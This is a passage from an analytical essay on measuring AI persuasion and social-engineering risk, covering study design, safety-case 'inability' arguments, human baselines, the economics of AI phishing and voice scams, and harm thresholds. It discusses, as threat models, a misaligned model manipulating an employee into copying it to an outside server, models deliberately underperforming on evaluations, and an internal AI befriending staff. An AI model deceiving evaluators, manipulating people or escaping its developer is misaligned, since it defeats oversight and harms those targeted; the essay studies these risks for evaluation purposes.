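None of the acts cost much. In the policy studies, people could give away some or all of a bonus of £3, $3 or 180 rupees. In the investment studies, they could stake a further bonus, of £1 in Britain, on the strategy they had just chosen, and the researchers told them the stake might double, stay the same or halve. If participants thought these outcomes equally likely, they would expect an average return of (2 + 1 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 1.17 times the stake, so the bet would be quite sensible even without persuasion.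 People who accept a good bet aren't acting against their own interest, so we can learn little from their choices about whether the model could talk them into a bad one.

These shortcomings don't all bias the results in the same direction. A model looks better than it is when participants are willing and can't check its story, but it looks worse when it can't choose its targets, use a voice or contact people again later. Such a score therefore can't be treated as an upper or a lower bound on what the model could do.

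### Why the gaps exist

Researchers can't ethically run the most informative experiments. Kowal and colleagues mention a study that tested persuasion on members of a Reddit forum without telling them, which raised severe ethical concerns even though it avoided the most dangerous topics. Asking for consent solves the ethical problem but removes the surprise. People who join an experiment on investment advice expect to get advice, so their responses don't show how a busy employee would react to an unexpected lie over the phone.

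The second obstacle is cost, partly because rare successes need large samples. Let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates of two models. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly this many people per model:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between rates of 3% and 5% takes about 1,500 people per group, or 3,000 in total. A company can pay that many people to chat for ten minutes, but paying them to chat every day for a month would cost far more, and many would drop out.

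Simulated targets are popular because they avoid both problems. They cost little and nobody gets hurt. But they don't behave like people, and the models that talk to them may behave differently than they would with people. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with simulated ones, the persuading model used manipulative techniques more often, which they attributed to differences in how real and simulated people interact. A simulated employee also has no job to lose and no queue of callers waiting. The compliance rate of simulated targets isn't an estimate of the rate for real people unless somebody has compared the two on the same task.

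Some gaps are harder to justify, because evaluators could test target selection, research and the invention of pretexts without deceiving anybody. To test people who aren't expecting an attack, they could use penetration tests or training campaigns, as the university in Braunschweig did with AI-written phishing emails. Such tests can't go as far as real theft, but they can measure whether an unsuspecting employee would give up a password.

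### Whether one score predicts the rest

A developer could argue that these gaps don't matter much because persuasion is a general skill. If a model that is better at changing opinions is also better at everything else on the list, one good opinion test is enough. Developers reason similarly whenever they use a proxy evaluation, and the argument has some merit, since most of these tasks require a model to understand what people want and write fluently.

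*CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in longer conversations, provides some support for a general factor. It compares models' manipulation scores with their ratings on a public leaderboard of general ability. Of the five models with the highest ratings, four also had the highest manipulation scores. The fifth, GPT-5.4, had the second-highest rating but scored lower on manipulation, possibly because of how OpenAI trained it. But these scores measure how a model behaves, and the DeepMind studies found that manipulative behaviour is a poor predictor of success with real people.

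The petition experiments are more direct evidence, and they support the opposite conclusion. The correlation of 0.05 between effects on opinions and effects on signatures is based on only 15 data points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55. Even at the top of that range, the effect on opinions would account for only about 30% of the variation in signatures (0.55² ≈ 0.30). A developer who used opinion scores to choose the safest model could easily choose the wrong one.

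Akbulut and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared the AI with the flashcards on four outcomes. The table shows where at least one version of the AI did significantly better than the flashcards.

| Topic | Strengthened an opinion | Reversed an opinion | Small commitment | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Yes | Yes (petition) | No (donation) |
| Investments | Yes | Yes | No (talk to an adviser) | Yes (stake the bonus) |
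| Food supplements | No, and one version did worse | Yes | No (talk to an adviser) | No (pay for a trial) |

The AI reversed opinions on all three topics, but people acted on the change in different ways or not at all. In the supplement studies, it changed some minds but had no detectable effect on behavior. The table exaggerates the contrast a little, because two nearly equal effects can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. The flashcards for supplements were also unusually persuasive, which left the AI less room to improve on them.

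Indian participants were more likely than British and American ones to make both kinds of commitment on policy and health, although their existing opinions strengthened less. The comparison pools people who talked to the AI with people who only read flashcards, so the difference may reflect a greater general willingness to say yes. Estimating compliance from changes in opinion is still risky, because the same change can accompany quite different behaviour in different countries.

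Opinion scores may also transfer poorly to social engineering. The AI's lead over elite debaters seems to have come from the number of facts it supplied, and supplying facts would be little help to a caller trying to get a password. If opinion tests mainly reward supplying facts, a developer could train a model to do worse on them without making it any less able to impersonate the IT department.

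Evaluators could check whether opinion tests and authorised phone or phishing tests rank models similarly by giving the same models both. With eight models, as in AREG, they could easily miss even a moderately strong correlation. They would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5.

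## What the human figures can show about an AI system's limits

Suppose a developer tests a model, finds that it persuades no better than people do, and concludes that it is safe to release. This is an inability argument, and it depends on four premises:

1. Skilled people succeed at the harmful task at no more than a certain rate.
2. The model does no better than people on a proxy evaluation.
3. Results on the proxy evaluation track results on the harmful task.
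4. The harm would be tolerable if the model succeeded at the human rate.

All four are doubtful for targeted influence. For some threats, the argument would fail even if the developer could prove the first three, because a model can make far more attempts than people can.

### How developers make the argument

*Safety Cases* compares the model to a robber who can't steal a diamond because he is an infant. The developer lists the ways the model could cause harm, designs a safe proxy task for each, and shows that the model fails these tasks even after extra training on human demonstrations. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will take this form, and that most of the work will be justifying the thresholds and the validity of the tests.

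A system that refuses to cause harm may still be able to cause it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) groups refusal with inability, listing a system that can't cause serious harm however anyone modifies it alongside one whose training makes it refuse. The second system is more like a robber who has promised not to steal, because it still has the skills and anyone who can undo the training can use them.

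*Safety case template for frontier AI* defines its cyber attack thresholds by human skill levels, such as whether a model could raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Its example concerns software flaws, not deception.

In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to influence. They consider a model that works inside an AI company and might persuade an employee to copy the model to an outside server. They would use human results only to help interpret the model's scores. Their example pass mark is absolute and requires 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts at each test task.

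### A human rate that is probably too high

An inability argument needs an upper limit on what skilled people achieve. Records of con artists and social engineers rarely include a proper count of refusals, and it matters whether the resulting error makes their success rates look too high or too low.

Suppose experts succeed 5% of the time, but the developer, relying on stories of successful cons, estimates 40%. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would be judged worse than human, although it succeeds four times as often as the experts. Overestimating the human rate is the dangerous mistake, since underestimating it would only cause a false alarm. A developer who relies on memoirs and news reports will tend to overestimate it because those sources leave out failures.

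Experiments with volunteers avoid this problem, but *Safety case template for frontier AI* acknowledges that participants may not have the motivation or the practical constraints of real attackers. A student paid a fixed fee for making calls has little reason to try a fifth approach after four refusals. Giving up early would make the human success rate too low and make the model look more dangerous than it is.

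### Where people have already lost

Models can now do better than people in text conversations with strangers. Leading models have out-argued elite debaters, and an AI agent did better than lightly trained staff in a week of friendly messages. A developer could still claim a narrower limit, such as a model being worse than professional callers at getting passwords by phone. Nobody has tested that properly, so the developer can't yet assume it.

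### From a short chat to a four-month campaign

Proxy results generalize poorly, even between similar tasks. Akbulut and colleagues found that success on one topic poorly predicted success on another, and that outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. With about 10,000 participants, even modest differences can be statistically significant. Still, if developers can't assume that a result holds across countries, they should be slow to assume that a ten-minute chat predicts how a long fraud would go.

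Small errors in estimating the success rate at each stage also become large errors over a long campaign. An operator who must get through ten stages succeeds in about 35% of campaigns (0.9^10) with a 90% chance at each stage, but in only about 11% with an 80% chance. A test too imprecise to separate 80% from 90% therefore leaves a threefold uncertainty about the whole campaign, even if it covers every stage. Existing tests cover only a few stages. The calculation assumes that one failure ends the campaign, but a real operator can often go back and repair a stage that went wrong.

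Dassanayake and colleagues describe an indirect way round this problem, by showing that the model lacks an ability that any such campaign needs. They suggest three such abilities: awareness of its own situation, strategic planning, and understanding what other people think and feel. They consider this weaker evidence than testing the attack itself, because the list might be incomplete and a model might make up for one weakness with another strength. Such evidence also goes out of date quickly. Their examples of poor long-term planning come from models of 2025 or earlier, and a developer would have to repeat the tests for every new model.

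### Many cheap attempts

The expected number of victims is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, so an inability argument that compares only success rates is incomplete. Suppose ten human callers each make 100 calls a day and succeed 2% of the time. Together they find 20 victims a day. An AI system with a quarter of their success rate, 0.5%, that makes 100,000 calls a day finds 500 victims, 25 times as many.

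The best public cost figures for AI calls come from ViKing, the calling system that Figueiredo and colleagues tested in 2024. A call in which it tried to extract a secret lasted 109 seconds on average and cost 38.5 cents. Speech synthesis accounted for 72% of that and the language model for only about an eighth. Dividing the cost by the success rate gives the cost of a success:

- $0.385 / 0.77 = $0.50 for participants who had received no warning
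- $0.385 / 0.33 ≈ $1.16 for those who had received the strongest warning

Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that warnings could deter attackers by more than doubling the cost of each success. This seems optimistic, since the higher cost is still only $1.16. But both costs depend on success rates among people who were playing secretaries and guarding invented secrets. At a success rate of 1%, each success would cost $38.50, and at 0.1%, $385. Even that is well below the roughly $1,000 that one call-centre group paid its marketers for each new victim, although talking somebody into a deposit would take longer than two minutes.

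Human callers weren't necessarily more expensive than AI callers in 2024. At $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use, 109 seconds of talking costs about 17 cents. The AI system ViKing was cheaper only if the human spent less than about half the working day talking to targets. If the price of an AI call fell tenfold, to about 4 cents, even the lowest-paid callers would struggle to compete.

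### The profit on a phishing email

Heiding and colleagues worked out what a phisher would earn from the emails in their 2024 experiment. Their expected profit per email is:

m × p × q − (w × t + C)

Here m is the money from a successful fraud, p is the chance of a click, q is the chance that a click leads to money, w is the hourly wage, t is the time spent on the email, and C is the cost of computing and sending. They set m at $136, an industry average. They based q on conversion rates from legitimate marketing, with 2.35% as the middle value.

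| | AI | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 54% | 54% |
| Human time per email | 1 minute | 30 minutes |
| Other costs | $0.05 | $0.01 |
| Expected profit at $5.47 an hour | $1.58 | −$1.01 |

The success rates are the same, so almost all of the difference comes from labour. Heiding and colleagues also estimate that building the AI system takes 260 hours and costs $16,120. At $1.58 per email, a phisher would recover this cost after 10,213 targets. That number falls to 2,859 if 7.9% of clicks lead to money and rises to 54,123 if 0.6% do.

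These estimates are rough, and the comparison with human experts is unfair. It counts half an hour of expert time for every recipient, but the experts wrote one email and sent it to their whole group. Spread over 24 recipients, the half hour comes to 75 seconds each, and the experts' profit rises to about $1.61, slightly more than the AI's. Heiding and colleagues argue that one email wouldn't suit a larger and more varied group. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

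The 54% click rate is also high. At the 10% click rate for AI emails among employees in Braunschweig, the middle break-even point would rise to more than 80,000 targets. Heiding and colleagues add that they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so all their profit estimates are probably too high. Their model also doesn't apply to a single valuable target. They mention John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign and whose emails Russian hackers stole after a phishing attack. An attacker who wants one person's emails for political reasons doesn't care about an average payoff of $136 and may be willing to spend a week on the message.

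### Obstacles that talk doesn't remove

More attempts don't always mean proportionally more harm, because persuasion is only one step in a crime. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that stealing a bank password is the easy part. American banks have to refund customers for unauthorised transfers, so they make sure they can reverse them. When thieves took $2 million from one company, its bank recovered $1.8 million.

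Thieves need a "mule", a person who receives the stolen money and passes it on in a form that nobody can reverse. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 and wires $8,100 to the thief. The bank then discovers the fraud, refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The thief keeps the $8,100, and the mule bears the loss.

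Mules are scarce. Florêncio and Herley cite a 2010 estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen passwords for every available mule. If that was right, a model that doubled the supply of passwords would have added almost nothing to the thieves' income.

This bottleneck is less reassuring than it looks. Most mules think they have taken a real job, so recruiting them is itself targeted influence, and a persuasive model could recruit more. The argument is also about stolen passwords, whereas victims of romance-baiting send the money themselves, often in cryptocurrency. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion of stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years.

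The cost that identity checks add to each contact varies widely. Scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that the identity documents for a fake social media profile often cost $70 to $100. If the platform bans the profile after 100 messages, that is 70 cents to $1 per message, more than a ViKing call costs. For email, Heiding and colleagues assume that a phisher has to buy a new web domain for about $1 after every 100 emails, or about one cent per email. A platform that makes fake accounts expensive may therefore do more to limit N than one that tries to detect persuasive messages.

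AI may weaken some of these checks too. Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. Its members also generated images of forged passports and legal notices. But a forged passport that convinces a lonely person in a chat may not pass a bank's checks, especially if the bank opens accounts only in person.

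Success rates will probably fall as attempts multiply. Florêncio and Herley compare online theft to overfishing, because more thieves share a pool of money that shrinks as banks and customers become more careful. If a model is tested on 100 people who have never encountered an AI fraudster, its success rate may overstate how well it would do with people who hear from one every day.

### Losing to novices and matching students

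Experts should do at least as well as novices, so a model that does worse than novices at a complete task is also worse than experts. A small test may be enough to show this. At Twente, students with a script got 40% of unwarned staff to install software. A model as good as the students would have about a one in 4.5 million chance (0.6^30) of failing 30 times in a row, so 30 straight failures under the same conditions would be strong evidence that it was worse than they were.

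Matching the students would be little evidence of how the model compares with professionals. A finding that the model only reached the level of beginners would not be reassuring either, because beginners succeed so often.

A model's failure is good evidence of a limit only if the developer has tried hard to make the model succeed. ViKing had trouble when people read out a password one character at a time, because it took each pause for the end of the answer and interrupted. Better speech software could fix that without making the model more persuasive. A model might also fail on purpose. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that deceiving evaluators about one's abilities is a form of manipulation. One check they describe is to add random noise to the model's parameters. Noise should make an incapable model steadily worse, but it may at first improve one that is holding back, by disrupting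 whatever makes it hold back.

Even if an AI system fails an easy task in a fair test, it may still succeed at harder ones. The cyber template starts with the least sophisticated attacks, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This assumes that AI and people find the same things difficult. There is reason to doubt that, since a system can beat champion debaters and still have trouble with a spelled-out password.

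### Better than people, or below a fixed rate

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023), which the company has since replaced, used both relative and absolute thresholds for persuasion risk. The medium and high thresholds were relative to human persuaders. A model's risk was medium if it was about as persuasive as typical human writing or a conversation with a random person, and high if it matched a "country-wide change agent". The critical threshold, which was close to absolute, was that the model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

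The scale had no separate level for a con artist or a case officer. A model that talked 30% of people out of their savings would have been a disaster, but it would have fallen short of "almost anyone". OpenAI also wrote that a medium-risk model could affect social engineering much like "hiring a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce". It still allowed the release of models up to medium risk, and so accepted a problem it had recognised. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI relaxed this limit in April 2025, when it also stopped tracking persuasion.

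A relative threshold has advantages. If people and the model approach similar targets with the same request, odd features of the test affect both, and the developer doesn't need to predict how many attacks will follow. But the result depends on which people take part. The threshold also becomes more lenient as human operators start to use AI, since each new model then has to beat people who already have help from the previous one.

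An absolute threshold limits the harm directly. If society would accept V victims from N attempts, the success rate must stay below V/N. For 100 victims in ten million attempts, that is 0.001%, and a tester would need about 300,000 attempts without a success to establish it with 95% confidence. The 0.1% threshold that Dassanayake and colleagues suggest is easier to establish, but at 99% confidence it still requires about 4,600 consecutive failed attempts for each task. Google DeepMind's nine studies together had enough participants to test two such tasks.

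Even a 0.1% success rate may be too high. Dassanayake and colleagues give a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model copies itself out of the company as an example of an acceptable risk. A model that made one attempt a year, with a 0.1% chance of success, would exceed this a thousandfold unless other safeguards stopped nearly all of its successful attempts. If it made 1,000 independent attempts, it would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

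### Matching the human records to the threats

The most useful human record depends on the threat, and so does the threshold.

| Threat | Closest human record | Suitable threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mass fraud | Fraud surveys, call-centre files, the Chicago fake scam | Absolute: expected victims and the cost of each |
| Entry to an organisation | Phishing and phone tests that counted refusals | Absolute: the chance that at least one employee complies |
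| Turning one insider | Spy recruitment and "Mr Big" operations | Relative to experts, if the attacker already has experts |

A comparison with the best con artists is irrelevant to mass fraud. The scam compounds make their money with coerced beginners, so a model only needs to match a beginner at a lower price. A developer could still argue that banks and platforms would limit the damage, but that argument relies on safeguards and doesn't show that the model is incapable of fraud.

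Entry to an organisation is similar, because one success among many employees is enough. In a company of 200 people, assuming independent attempts, each employee's chance of complying would have to be less than 0.026% to keep the chance of a breach below 5%. Ordinary phishing emails already succeed far more often than that. A model no better than people would therefore still get in, and companies have to rely on defences that work after somebody has made a mistake.

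An inability argument is most likely to hold for the threat of turning one insider. Few people are suitable targets, and a thousand copies of a model can't all befriend the same engineer without arousing suspicion. A model no better than a human case officer would add little to a state that already employs hundreds of them, though it could add a great deal to a criminal group that has none. But the human record is also poorest for this threat, since no published source reports how many people refused to spy.

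A model that works inside the organisation is harder to compare with a case officer. It doesn't have to find its targets or invent a reason to talk to them, because employees bring it their problems every day. It may also have dozens of suitable targets and years in which to approach them, so it may not be limited to the small number of attempts that makes an outside recruiter less worrying.
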